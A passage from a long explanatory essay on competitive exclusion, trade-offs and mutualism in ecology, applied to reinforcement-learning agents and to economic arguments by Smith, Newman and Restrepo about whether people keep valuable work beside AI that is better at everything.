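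One explanation is that the competition never finishes. In the example with one resource, B would take about three months to fall to 1% of its earlier numbers. If the weather or the season changes in B's favour before then, B can recover. But a changing environment may only delay exclusion, unless the changes help whichever species is rare. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* distinguishes between species dividing up resources, which is consistent with the exclusion principle, and species responding differently to changing conditions, which can let more of them coexist than the principle allows.

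*Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Savile, 1960) describes closely related Arctic plants that often grow side by side despite having extremely similar needs. Savile argued that the physical environment frequently overrides competition in such severe conditions. If the cold keeps two neighbouring species scarce, either one is unlikely to crowd out the other.

Ecologists have proposed many mechanisms like these. Tilman wrote that they "have solved the paradox of diversity, but the mystery remains", because nobody knew which of them let hundreds of plant species share a hectare of rainforest.

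The exclusion principle is hard to refute because coexistence has so many possible explanations. If one of two similar species dies out, a believer can count this as confirmation, and if both survive, the believer can assume that their niches differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply to Hardin in the same journal, called the principle a "trite maxim" that might lead ecologists to neglect important evidence.

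Hardin had already accepted that nobody could test the principle by itself. He compared it to Newton's first law, according to which a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Gravity acts on every body, so nobody ever sees one move in a perfectly straight line, and an observer can always attribute the deviation to a force. Physicists test the law together with the rest of Newton's theory, and Hardin thought that ecologists should likewise test whole models. He admitted that ecologists were far from being able to predict outcomes. In more than a decade of experiments with two species of flour beetle, the ecologist Thomas Park found that one species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the survivor was not always the same species.

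Chesson's condition partly answers the objection, because researchers can measure overlap and ability before they know which species will survive, and so can make forecasts that may turn out to be wrong. *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, for example, used the condition to forecast the temperature at which one species of fruit fly would drive out another.

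Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022), in *Moving beyond the “Diversity Paradox”*, accept that the exclusion principle is logically true but doubt that it helps much in understanding real communities. They surveyed recent studies of coexistence and found that, in the average study, only 41% of the species pairs met the conditions for coexistence, and the most common result was that no pair did. They also cite a 1969 experiment in which two competing species persisted together without meeting the mathematical conditions.

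Some of the pairs that failed may be on their way to exclusion, but too slowly for anyone to have seen it. In other cases the tests may have missed what keeps the species together, since most consider two species at a time and leave out the effects of all the others. Simha and her colleagues recommend that ecologists treat coexistence as the normal state of nature and look for special reasons when a species disappears.

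## How species survive beside one that is better at everything

In 1979 the biologist Richard Law imagined a *Darwinian demon*, an organism that breeds from birth, has unlimited offspring and never dies. In 2004 the ecologists Jamie Kneitel and Jonathan Chase wrote about a *Hutchinsonian demon*, a hypothetical species that is the best at colonising new places, using every resource and escaping enemies. It would presumably drive all its competitors to extinction.

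Nobody has found a species that is better at everything, and ecologists usually explain this by *trade-offs*, in which improving one ability reduces another. A plant has only so much energy, so making more seeds leaves it less for growing roots. *About Darwinian Demons, varying winners and lost losers in phytoplankton*, a short article by a researcher on the subject, treats the diversity of nature as indirect evidence for trade-offs, because a perfect all-rounder would have wiped out everything else, but adds that there is surprisingly little direct evidence. The inference is reasonable but loose, since competitors can also live together for a long time because one is slow to displace the other.

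### Trade-offs in a lake

Some direct evidence comes from Lake Constance, between Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Ehrlich, Kath and Gaedke (2020), in *The shape of a defense-growth trade-off*, used 853 samples of the lake's algae from 1979 to 1999 and sorted the algae into 36 types. They looked up each type's maximum growth rate and its defence against grazing. They based the defence score on how readily water fleas eat that type compared with a standard prey alga.

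Well-defended types of algae tended to grow slowly. The rank correlation between defence and growth was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. No type scored high on both. None scored low on both, probably because better competitors had already eliminated any that did. Fast-growing, poorly defended algae did well in early spring, and better-defended ones became relatively more common in summer, when grazing was heavier.

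The scores came from a statistical model that fills gaps in laboratory measurements, so some are estimates. A third ability, taking up scarce phosphate, showed no strong relationship with the other two. *Costs and benefits of predator-induced defence in a toxic diatom* also notes that researchers have rarely demonstrated the costs of defence convincingly in phytoplankton. Experiments on the toxic algae in its title have given conflicting results on whether making the toxin slows growth at all.

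A trade-off does not guarantee every species a place. As Ehrlich, Becks and Gaedke explain in *Trait–fitness relationships determine how trade-off shapes affect species coexistence*, the outcome depends on how much of one ability a species must give up to gain another. In the simplest case, an all-rounder that gives up only a little of each ability can exclude two specialists. If it must give up a lot of each, the specialists survive and the all-rounder dies out.

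### Colonising new places faster

A weaker competitor can live in places its rival has not reached. Suppose a habitat has many small sites, each with room for one plant. The stronger species takes any site where its seeds land, even if the weaker species is growing there, while the weaker one can settle only on empty sites. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (2026) calls this displacement competition and credits the two-species model to the ecologists Richard Levins and David Culver.

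Let p₁ and p₂ be the fractions of sites that the stronger and the weaker species occupy, c₁ and c₂ the rates at which they colonise new sites, and m the death rate of both. Then

dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

The last term is the rate at which the stronger species takes sites from the weaker one. The stronger species stops spreading when c₁(1 − p₁) equals m, so it occupies 1 − m/c₁ of the sites and leaves m/c₁ free. A few plants of the weaker species then grow in number at a rate of c₂(1 − p₁) − m − c₁p₁ per plant. Putting in the value of p₁ turns this into c₂m/c₁ − c₁, which is positive if

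c₂ > c₁²/m

For example, if m is 0.1 a year and c₁ is 0.2, the stronger species fills half the sites. The weaker one survives only if c₂ is above 0.4, more than twice its rival's rate. With a c₂ of 0.5, it fills a tenth of the sites.

The faster the stronger species colonises, the larger the lead in colonisation rate the weaker one needs. If c₁ rises to 0.4, the stronger species fills three-quarters of the sites and c₂ must be above 1.6, four times its rival's rate. If the stronger species is a demon, it colonises at least as fast as any other, so c₂ cannot exceed c₁. The condition could then hold only if c₁ were below m, but a species that colonises more slowly than it dies cannot maintain itself. The weaker species therefore always loses to a demon in this model.

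A rival that only partly escapes the trade-off can also eliminate many species. In *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018) simulated 250 communities, each with 20 plant species that could all coexist. They gave one species in each community a steady supply of seeds from outside, as a garden or pasture plant might have. In one community, the tenth-best competitor received the extra seeds. A supply large enough to colonise 2.5% of the sites in an empty plot eliminated three of the ten species ranked below it, and a supply four times as large eliminated seven. The nine better competitors were unaffected.

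Lowering the favoured species' death rate also caused extinctions. A plant can gain this advantage by leaving its diseases behind when people move it to another continent. On average, 473 European plant species that have spread in the United States are infected by 84% fewer fungi there than at home. Catford and colleagues note that most introduced species do not become dominant and that global extinctions from this cause have been rare so far. But they expect local extinctions to take tens to hundreds of generations, so a weaker species might seem secure long after its decline is inevitable.

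It is hard to tell whether real species coexist because the weaker competitors colonise faster. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025) proved in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies* that the model can reproduce any set of abundances with any ranking of the competitors, given suitable colonisation rates. The most common species might be the best competitor or the worst, so abundances alone cannot show whether this trade-off explains coexistence.

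The model also treats competition as all or nothing: a slightly better competitor takes a site just as surely as a far better one. Adler and Mosquera (2000), in *Is Space Necessary?*, examined a similar trade-off between competitive ability and death rate. They found that coexistence of an unlimited number of species depends on this assumption. When being slightly better brought only a small advantage, the model usually supported just a few species.

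### Predators, good years, refuges and immigration

Predators can protect weak competitors by eating strong ones. In the 1960s the ecologist Robert Paine removed the starfish from a stretch of shore in Washington State. Barnacles and mussels, which the starfish had been eating, spread and crowded out their neighbours, and the number of species fell from 15 to 8.

Predators can let a weaker species coexist stably with a stronger one if they multiply when the stronger species is common and decline when it is rare. A constant increase in the stronger species' death rate is not enough. In the earlier example of competition for one resource, species A could live on half as much of the resource as species B. If predators doubled A's death rate, the two would be equally competitive, and any larger increase would let B exclude A. Ehrlich and colleagues describe the feedback in algae, where large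 numbers of fast-growing, poorly defended types feed more grazers, which gives the defended types an advantage. This feedback would not work against a demon, which by definition escapes its enemies.

Changing weather can help a weaker species if its good years differ from its rival's. Suppose two tree species compete for space, and a tenth of each species' adults die every year. Each species fills the gaps in proportion to the number of seedlings it produces. In half the years, an adult of the weaker species produces four times as many seedlings as an adult of the stronger one, and in the other half it produces a fifth as many.

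When the weaker species is rare, nearly all its competitors belong to the stronger species. Its population is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 in a good year and by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 in a bad year, so it grows by about 20% over one of each. By the same calculation, the stronger species also recovers when rare. Ecologists call this the *storage effect*, because long-lived adults or dormant seeds preserve the gains of good years through bad ones. If all the adults died every year, the factors would be 4 and 0.2, and the weaker species would shrink by 20% over the two years.

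The storage effect requires the weaker species to do better than the stronger one in some years. If the stronger species produced more seedlings per adult in every kind of year and had the same death rate, the weaker trees would decline every year, and their long lives would only slow the decline.

A refuge is a place the stronger species cannot use. On the Scottish coast in the 1950s, the ecologist Joseph Connell found that one species of barnacle smothered and undercut another on the lower shore. The weaker species survived higher up, where the stronger one dried out at low tide. A rival could be better at everything on the lower shore and still leave this refuge, but a species that was better everywhere could live on the upper shore too, so the refuge would no longer exist.

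Immigration can sustain a weaker population even beside a species that is better at everything. Suppose the population shrinks by 20% a year but ten individuals arrive each year. It settles at about 50, where it loses ten a year and gains ten. Because the population depends on these arrivals, it will dwindle away if the stronger species reaches the place they come from and the arrivals stop.

### People as the dominant species

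People are probably the closest real example of a Darwinian demon, a hypothetical species that is better than its competitors at everything. They live on every continent, eat many kinds of plants and animals, and have killed or driven off most of the predators that used to threaten them.

One measure of the effect on other species is *biomass*, the total weight of a group of organisms. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the weight of carbon in every major group of living things. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates live weight instead. A mammal's live weight is about six times its carbon weight, because two-thirds of its body is water and carbon is half of the rest.

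| Millions of tonnes | Carbon (Bar-On and colleagues) | Live weight (Greenspoon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 100 | 630 |
| People | 60 | 390 |
| Wild land mammals | 3 | 22 |
| Wild marine mammals | 4 | 39 |

Wild mammals make up about 6% of the live weight of all mammals. The estimate for wild land mammals is uncertain, with a 95% range of 13 to 38 million tonnes, because Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues had population counts for only 392 species and used a model to estimate the other 4,413. Santini and colleagues extrapolated from local population densities for just 158 species and reached 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon and colleagues argue in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that this method produces unreasonably high populations. Even 55 million tonnes would be less than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

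Much of the decline happened between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, when roughly half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out, partly because of human activity. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the biomass of wild land mammals is now about a seventh of what it was before those extinctions, although the total for all mammals, including people and livestock, has roughly quadrupled. The early figures are very rough, and according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, news media and environmental groups have largely ignored the uncertainty.

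The more recent decline is better documented. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. A species can survive beside people and still lose most of its numbers. Marine mammals lost about 70% of their biomass over this period, but only about 2% of their species died out.

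### Which species have survived people

Species that people use have done best by total weight. Cattle alone weigh about 420 million tonnes. Domestic pigs weigh 40 million tonnes, almost twice as much as all wild land mammals, and dogs weigh about as much as those wild mammals. Farmers feed livestock, breed them and keep predators away, so the animals no longer have to compete for a place in the wild. However, their numbers depend on what people want from them, and the number of working horses fell as tractors spread. Most livestock also live only until it pays to slaughter them, so a large population doesn't mean that the animals live well.

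Other species live off human waste and in human buildings, though nobody wants them there. Raccoons tend to live at higher densities near people than in the wild. Greenspoon and colleagues left house mice and black and brown rats out of their total for wild mammals because these species do so well in cities. In these cases the stronger species creates the niche by accident, and better waste collection could shrink it.

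People can also help a species by removing its enemies. White-tailed deer have probably benefited from the decline of wolves. Their numbers in North America have recovered over the past century to about the level before European colonisation, and they weigh more in total than any other wild land mammal, at 2.7 million tonnes. It is hard to put the deer in a single category of survivor, because people also hunt them, manage their numbers and plant crops that they eat.

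Some species survive in places people do not want. About 10 million crabeater seals live on the sea ice around Antarctica, and together they weigh about four times as much as all the world's moose. Bacteria hold about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, over a thousand times as much as people do, and around 90% of it is deep underground. A refuge lasts only until the stronger species finds a use for it. The open ocean protected blue whales until industrial whaling fleets could hunt them there. Before that, there may have been more than ten times as many as there are today.

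Finally, people protect some species on purpose. An international moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, and the biomass of marine mammals has risen moderately in recent decades. On land, *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared 73 sites in a dry forest region in Brazil with a model of the mammals that used to live there. The average weight of medium and large mammals at a site had fallen 77%, from about 390 to 90 kilograms. The sites with the most mammals left coincided with the protected areas. Protection probably explains part of this, though governments may have created reserves where wildlife was already doing better.

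### How far the comparison goes

People are far from being a demon. They and their livestock account for only about 8% of the carbon in animals, while insects, crustaceans and their relatives account for about half and fish for about a third. People do not compete with most of these animals for food or living space. A demon would use every resource, so the survival of beetles and herring beside people is weak evidence that anything could survive beside a demon.

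Competition also caused only part of the decline in wild mammals. Whalers, for example, killed whales for their oil and meat and were not competing with them for krill. The biomass figures combine losses from such killing with losses from reduced land and food, so they cannot show how wild mammals would have fared against a rival that competed with them but did not kill them.

The comparison is even looser for a worker beside a machine, since a person has legal rights and can learn a new trade when work runs short. But the trade-offs that protect weaker species come from the limits of living bodies. An alga that defends itself grows more slowly, whereas engineers may be able to improve one ability of a machine without making another worse, or to improve both by using more hardware and energy.

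## Division of labour between species and between learning agents

Some species trade resources that they could otherwise compete for. Mycorrhizal fungi grow into the roots of many plants, including all conifers and many grasses. They supply the plant with phosphorus and other nutrients and receive sugar in return. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a *mutualism*.

### Ricardo's theory applied to plants and fungi

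In 1998 the ecologists Mark Schwartz and Jason Hoeksema used comparative advantage to explain how such trade could arise. Earlier models of mutualism, adapted from equations for competitors and predators, implied that mutualisms should be rare, though they are common. Populations in those models also tended to grow without limit.

In the new model, two species each need two resources, such as carbon and phosphorus, and differ in the relative cost of acquiring them. Each species does best by concentrating on one resource and trading for the other, even if one species is worse at acquiring both. Schwartz told Science News (1998) that the one real constraint on a trader is that it can't be "equally bad at making everything."

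The model predicts that trade will occur where exchange uses few resources and cheating can be prevented or does little harm, and that it will stop when the gains vanish. Consistent with this, plants form fewer partnerships with fungi in phosphorus-rich soils, where they can get enough phosphorus by themselves.

*An Economic Framework of Microbial Trade* has since extended the argument to microbes that exchange the molecules they need for growth, and again finds gains from trade even when one species is more productive at making all of them. *Expanding comparative-advantage biological market models* adds that the gains depend on both what each partner needs and what it is good at acquiring.

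### Gaining from trade and still dying out

These models compare an individual that trades with one that does not. They do not follow the two populations over time, and a species can die out even if it gains from every exchange.

Suppose an individual of the stronger species can collect 12 units of carbon or 6 of phosphorus in a day, and one of the weaker species can collect 1 of carbon or 2 of phosphorus, the same figures as for the designs and checks. Each individual of either species needs 1 unit of both resources a day to survive.

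At this stage, the weaker species cannot survive alone, because it would spend the whole day collecting its carbon. It can survive by collecting 2 units of phosphorus and trading one of them for carbon. If it receives more than 1 unit of carbon in return, it has something extra for growth, and the stronger species gains if it gives less than 2.

But the stronger species also thrives and multiplies, so the resources become scarcer. Suppose this continues until every individual collects at a quarter of its earlier rate. The stronger species can now collect 3 units of carbon or 1½ of phosphorus, which is just enough to meet its needs. The weaker one can collect a quarter of a unit of carbon or half a unit of phosphorus.

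Without trade, the weaker individual must work six days to collect what it needs for one. If it trades phosphorus at the best possible rate, 2 units of carbon per unit of phosphorus, it must still work three days, so it starves anyway.

Better terms of trade cannot solve this problem, because a second member of the stronger species could replace the weaker partner, eat the same amount and collect more of either resource. Two members of the stronger species can therefore survive wherever a mixed pair can, and in some places where a mixed pair cannot. In the example, the weaker species could maintain its population only if it needed at most a third as much of each resource, or if something else stopped the stronger species from multiplying so far.

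### Trade between species that compete for two resources

*A resource ratio theory of cooperation* (de Mazancourt and Schwartz, 2010) adds trade to Tilman's model and follows the populations of two species. In Tilman's model, the two can coexist without trade if each can survive on less of one resource than the other species can.

In the earlier example, species A could live on 1 unit of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus in the water, while species B needed 3 of nitrogen and 2 of phosphorus. With both species present, the water settled at 3 units of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus. If uptake rises in proportion to the level in the water, A could then absorb three times as much nitrogen as it can use, and B twice as much phosphorus. Each could take up a surplus of the nutrient the other is short of. In Tilman's model the surplus stays in the water, but de Mazancourt and Schwartz let each individual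 collect it and give some to a partner.

To see the effect, suppose an individual of A must take in 1 unit of nitrogen and 2 of phosphorus a day to replace its losses, while one of B must take in 2 of nitrogen and 1 of phosphorus. A trading pair can hold steady when the water contains only 1.8 units of nitrogen and 3 of phosphorus:

| | A collects | A needs | B collects | B needs | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
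| Nitrogen | 1.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | A gives B 0.8 |
| Phosphorus | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | B gives A 0.5 |

Individuals that do not trade cannot live at these levels, because A would run short of phosphorus and B of nitrogen. Trading pairs would therefore displace them. Trade also widens the range of nutrient supplies under which the two species can live together. However, where one species would otherwise exclude the other, the partnership must have evolved elsewhere first, because it needs long contact between the two.

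De Mazancourt and Schwartz call their condition comparative advantage, but it is stricter than Ricardo's. Each species must be able to deplete one resource further than the other species can, so each needs an absolute advantage in one resource. This is because an individual in their model can absorb both resources at full speed at once. It gives up nothing by collecting a surplus, and it cannot shift effort from one resource to the other as Ricardo's workers could. If species A could live on less of both resources than species B, B would have nothing useful to offer, because it would be even shorter of whichever resource A lacked.

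### Fewer individuals, but better competitors

When two species compete without trading, each always has less *biomass* (total weight) than it would have alone. With trade, a species can have more biomass than it would have alone, less than it would have under competition without trade, or an amount in between.

When both resources are scarce, trade increases the biomass of both species. When resources are plentiful but unbalanced, one species can come close to excluding the other. Trade then moves some resources from the stronger competitor to its partner, and the stronger competitor becomes less abundant.

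Evolution can favour a trade that shrinks a species because individuals also compete with members of their own species. Those with trading partners can live at resource levels too low for the rest, so an individual that stopped trading would lose to those that continued, even though the species might have had more biomass if none had ever traded.

To test whether trade would evolve, de Mazancourt and Schwartz simulated individuals that inherited two traits: how much of their surplus they gave away and how readily they stayed with a partner. The simulation began with coexisting species that did not trade. Over many generations, both traits increased until the pairs traded at the level the theory predicted. In the example they show, one species ended up with less biomass than before.

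The simulation kept the number of individuals in each species constant and let only their weight change, so it could not show either species dying out. Collecting a surplus also carried no penalty, which removed the main temptation to cheat. With a moderate penalty, trade took much longer to evolve and reached a lower level.

The model suggests that whether a fungus is a parasite should be judged by how plants with and without it compete, not just by how well they grow separately. In very poor soil, the plant cannot live even with the fungus. With a little more phosphorus, it can live only with the fungus, and with more still, it can live without the fungus but grows better with it. At even higher phosphorus levels, the plant grows less with the fungus than without it, which makes the fungus look like a parasite. Yet a plant with the fungus might still outcompete one without it if the two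 grew side by side. The researchers propose testing this by growing normal plants in competition with plants genetically modified to reject the fungus.

### Sorting without exchange

Comparative advantage can also determine where competitors live, even when they exchange nothing. A model from the early 1980s uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on others' choices, to study two species of desert shrub. Each shrub grows mainly shallow side roots or mainly a deep taproot. Surface water is easier to find than deep water, but shrubs with shallow roots take it from each other. If every shrub has shallow roots, each gets half as much surface water as it would without competition.

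In one version, species 1 can draw 1.6 times as much water from an uncrowded surface as from deep underground, and species 2 can draw 1.5 times as much. There is enough deep water for all the shrubs. If each species grew alone, 75% of species 1's shrubs would end up with shallow roots, and 67% of species 2's. At these proportions, the surface is so crowded that shallow and deep roots supply the same amount of water.

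When the two species live together in equal numbers, every shrub of species 1 grows shallow roots, but only a third of species 2 do. If species 1 makes up 70% of the shrubs, all of species 2 grow taproots. Both species would do better with shallow roots if the surface were uncrowded, but species 2 loses less by growing taproots instead, so a small difference in relative ability separates them almost completely.

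The model's placement of shrubs depends only on the ratios 1.6 and 1.5. It would not change if species 1 could draw ten times as much water from both layers as before. However, the model takes the proportion of each species as given and compares shrubs only with others of their own species. It can predict that the weaker species will grow deep roots, but not whether those roots will supply enough water for the species to survive.

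### Markets without contracts

Human traders can usually rely on contracts, but a fungus has no contract with a plant that takes its phosphorus and gives no sugar in return. Biological market theory studies how trade can last without enforcement when organisms can choose their partners. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) explains that a deal that would benefit both sides may still fail because one of them can cheat or find a better offer. Partner choice can discourage cheating, and it also makes traders compete and encourages them to specialise.

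Experiments have found that plants send more sugar to fungi that provide more phosphorus, and that fungi also favour generous plants. A market model of this partnership gives an exact condition for trade to last:

(Cₚ/Pₚ) ÷ (C_f/P_f) > nₚn_f / [(nₚ − 1)(n_f − 1)]

Cₚ is the most carbon a plant could acquire if it put all its effort into carbon, and Pₚ is the same for phosphorus. C_f and P_f are the corresponding maximums for a fungus. Each fungus trades with nₚ plants, and each plant with n_f fungi. The left side measures how much the two species' opportunity costs differ. It is 1 when those costs are equal, no matter how much better one species is at both tasks.

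For trade to last with two partners on each side, the ratio on the left of the inequality must be more than 4. With three on each side it must be more than 2.25, and with ten, more than about 1.23. The agents in the designs-and-checks example have a ratio of exactly 4, so under these rules their trade would narrowly fail with two partners on each side. With two on one side and three on the other, the threshold falls to 3 and their trade would last. If either side has only one partner, trade never lasts.

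More partners help because each trader has less control over the price. Suppose two fungi supply equal amounts of phosphorus to a plant, which divides its sugar between them in proportion to what each supplies. If one fungus doubles its supply, its share of the sugar rises from a half to two-thirds, a gain of 33%. With ten fungi, doubling its supply raises its share from 10% to about 18%, a gain of 82%. A fungus with many rivals therefore has more to gain from supplying extra phosphorus.

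Having no trade is also stable in this model if each species can get both resources by itself. Differences in opportunity cost are not enough to start trade, because an individual that starts giving resources away gains nothing unless the other species already gives something back.

### Losing an ability that trade replaces

Whenever trade lasts in the market model, at least one species stops collecting one of the resources and depends on its partner for it. This could explain why a large group of mycorrhizal fungi get all their carbon from plants. Once a fungus has a reliable supply of sugar, it gains nothing from being able to obtain carbon in other ways, so it is likely to lose that ability as it evolves.

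Specialisation can make a partnership more productive while leaving one partner unable to live outside it. A fungus that has lost the ability to get its own carbon can't survive without a partner to supply it, whereas England in Ricardo's example could go back to making its own wine, at a higher cost, if Portugal raised the price.

In *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance*, Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues (2016) extended the market model to ask whether evolution could favour a trait in one partner that makes the other dependent on trade. A fungus that reduces a plant's own ability to take up phosphorus makes the phosphorus it supplies more valuable, and can get more sugar in return. The restricted partner sometimes ends up worse off, but sometimes benefits, because restriction can preserve trade that would otherwise collapse.

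Most of this work is theoretical. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* objects that many models fix in advance whether a partner is helpful or harmful. A real partner may help at one time and act as a parasite at another.

### Learning agents that find different roles

Computer simulations let researchers watch roles develop without waiting for evolution. Most use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and gradually repeats the ones that bring more reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its *policy*.

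In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018), a group of agents grew when its average reward was higher, much as Thomas Malthus thought in 1798 that higher incomes made human populations grow. Crowding then reduced the reward each agent could get from the usual behaviour, which pushed agents to try something else.

In one of their games, agents ate two types of shrub that suppressed each other's growth. An agent earned more per shrub if it kept eating the same type, and lost this bonus when it switched. Agents specialising in one type also cleared space for the other, which helped agents that preferred it. The method exploited such gains from specialisation better than *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself.

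Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built *Neural MMO*, a simulated world modelled on online games with many players. Its agents had to find food and water and could attack each other. Agents trained in larger populations became more skilful and outcompeted those trained in smaller ones. When the researchers gave different groups separate neural networks instead of one shared policy, the groups spread into different parts of the world and competed less.

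All the agents began with the same physical abilities, and groups moved to another area because the first one was full. The experiment therefore resembles a single species spreading out more than a weaker species surviving beside a stronger one.

A learning program can get stuck on an easy way to earn a small reward and never find a harder way to earn a larger one. To prevent this, Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity Through Exclusion*, gave a single agent several policies that competed with each other. When one policy visited a situation often, training reduced the value the other policies expected from going there. This pushed the policies into different niches, and the agent could then use the best niche any of them had found.

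In a simulated chemistry with several ways to earn rewards, agents trained in this way escaped poor but tempting strategies and found better ones that standard methods missed. The researchers valued the less successful policies because they helped the search, and the agent no longer needed them once it had found the best niche.

### When a varied team earns more

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out when a team of agents that behave differently can earn more reward than a team whose agents all behave alike. In their basic model, each agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several tasks. One rule combines the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the task scores into the team's reward.

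Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. The table shows the best result for a uniform team, whose members divide their effort in the same way, and for a team whose members may divide it differently.

| How the efforts on a task combine | Best uniform team | Best team free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| The larger effort counts | ½ | 1 |
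| The efforts add up | 1 | 1 |
| The smaller effort counts | ½ | ½ |

If two agents have two tasks and only the larger effort on each task counts, the agents should take different tasks. For example, if two robots have to reach two places, a second robot at the same place adds nothing. If efforts add up, two agents that each split their time equally between the tasks do as well as two specialists. If only the smaller effort counts, as when two people must lift opposite ends of a table, the agents have to work together on both tasks.

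In general, whether variety can help depends on the curvature of the two rules. It can help when the rule for a task is *convex*, which roughly means that a given total of effort achieves more when it is concentrated in fewer agents. When an even spread achieves at least as much, a uniform team can always do as well as a varied one. The rule for combining tasks also matters, because if the team's reward were the higher of the two task scores, both agents could work on the same task and lose nothing.

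The researchers then tested the theory on agents that had to move around and learn over time. They wrote a program that adjusted the rules of a simulated environment to maximize the advantage of varied teams, and it arrived at the kinds of reward the theory had predicted.

In the basic model, the two agents have equal ability and either could take either task. The team benefits from dividing the labour because concentrated effort achieves more, not because of comparative advantage, and two copies of the same agent would benefit just as much. If one agent were weaker at both tasks, the condition would still imply that the team needs two roles, but a second copy of the stronger agent could fill either role better than the weaker agent could.

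The simulations by Leibo, Suarez and their colleagues show that agents with the same abilities can learn different roles when crowding or the rewards encourage it. They provide no direct evidence that a weaker agent would keep its role if the stronger one could learn it too. None of these four studies set out to test an agent that was worse at everything.

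## Copying the stronger agent: what the weaker agent's work is then worth

The owner of an AI system can run another copy whenever compute is available. If copies can take over every task, it is not obvious why anyone would still use a weaker agent.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people, but argues that the limited supply of compute could still leave most people with well-paid jobs. He published the essay in 2024 and reposted it with clarifications in 2026. In the repost he stresses that this outcome is only a possibility, and that it depends on some limit that applies to AI but not to people.

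### Compute goes to its best uses

Smith argues that compute limits an AI system the way time limits a person. Every copy of the system uses some compute, while people use none, and the supply at any given moment is limited.

In Smith's main example, one gigaflop of compute (a billion calculations a second) can do $1,000 worth of doctoring in an hour-long appointment or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the AI system does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI system sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus the value of whatever else the human can do, which he takes to be much less than $200. The human therefore keeps the doctoring job, even though the AI system is five times better at it.

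Many readers answered that compute will become too cheap for any of this to matter. Smith replies that someone must still choose where to use it. As more AI makes society richer, people spend more on the things AI does best, which makes compute more valuable in those uses. He expects the opportunity cost of compute to rise without limit, and thinks people's pay could rise too. If output per person reached $10 million a year, customers would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

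Smith is right that compute keeps an opportunity cost as long as it has another use. But that cost depends on what one more gigaflop would add, which may be far less than the first one did. After enough compute has gone into engineering, another gigaflop there might add only $1,000, and using it to treat patients would be worth just as much. If five human appointments are worth one AI appointment, the human doctor's hour saves a fifth of a gigaflop and is worth $200. A patient could buy the better appointment for $1,000, so nobody would pay $2,000 for the human one, however rich they were.

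### Newman's objections

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, Steve Newman objects that Smith's argument leaves out costs that are small today but might grow.

A weaker agent's work is worth less if its mistakes do harm. Newman expects patients to prefer an AI surgeon with a higher success rate, and firms to stop letting people drive delivery vans if AI drives more safely. Most jobs also use valuable inputs, and AI may get more out of them. Suppose an AI system can turn $500 of materials into a product worth $1,000, while a person can turn them into one worth $600. The AI system adds $500 to the value of the materials, and the person adds $100. If the person's product were worth less than $500, the work would reduce the value of the materials, and nobody would want it even for free.

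Newman also notes that finding a person, agreeing on a price and explaining the job may take longer than an AI system would need to do it. In the example of designs and checks, the stronger agent takes ten minutes to do a check. If it became a hundred times faster at both tasks, its opportunity costs would stay the same, but a check would take it only six seconds. It would then lose time by handing over a check if explaining the job and correcting the result took it more than six seconds.

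His other practical objection is that the work left for people might change faster than they can retrain. Smith shares this worry, and imagines AI taking over medicine, then people becoming the better choice again ten years later, after medical schools have withered.

In March 2024, Newman and Smith exchanged emails, which Newman (2024) published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why a ruler who cared only about material wealth would use any resources to feed and house people when those resources could build more chip factories. Smith answered that this depends on whether something besides energy limits the supply of chips. He cited Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman replied that the world could still keep building factories, of the older kind if necessary, and Smith agreed.

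They eventually agreed that people would have plenty of work if a natural limit, or a legal one such as a cap on energy for data centres, kept AI from expanding indefinitely. Without a limit, a society could still share out the wealth. Without a limit or such sharing, many people might become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced all human skills. Newman does not expect a serious natural limit.

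### An economy in which compute can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages if there is no such limit. The paper starts from two premises.

One premise is that AI becomes able to do every kind of work that people do, given enough compute. The compute needed may differ enormously between kinds of work, but for each kind it eventually settles at a finite level above zero. The premise covers physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and even work such as therapy, where Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch.

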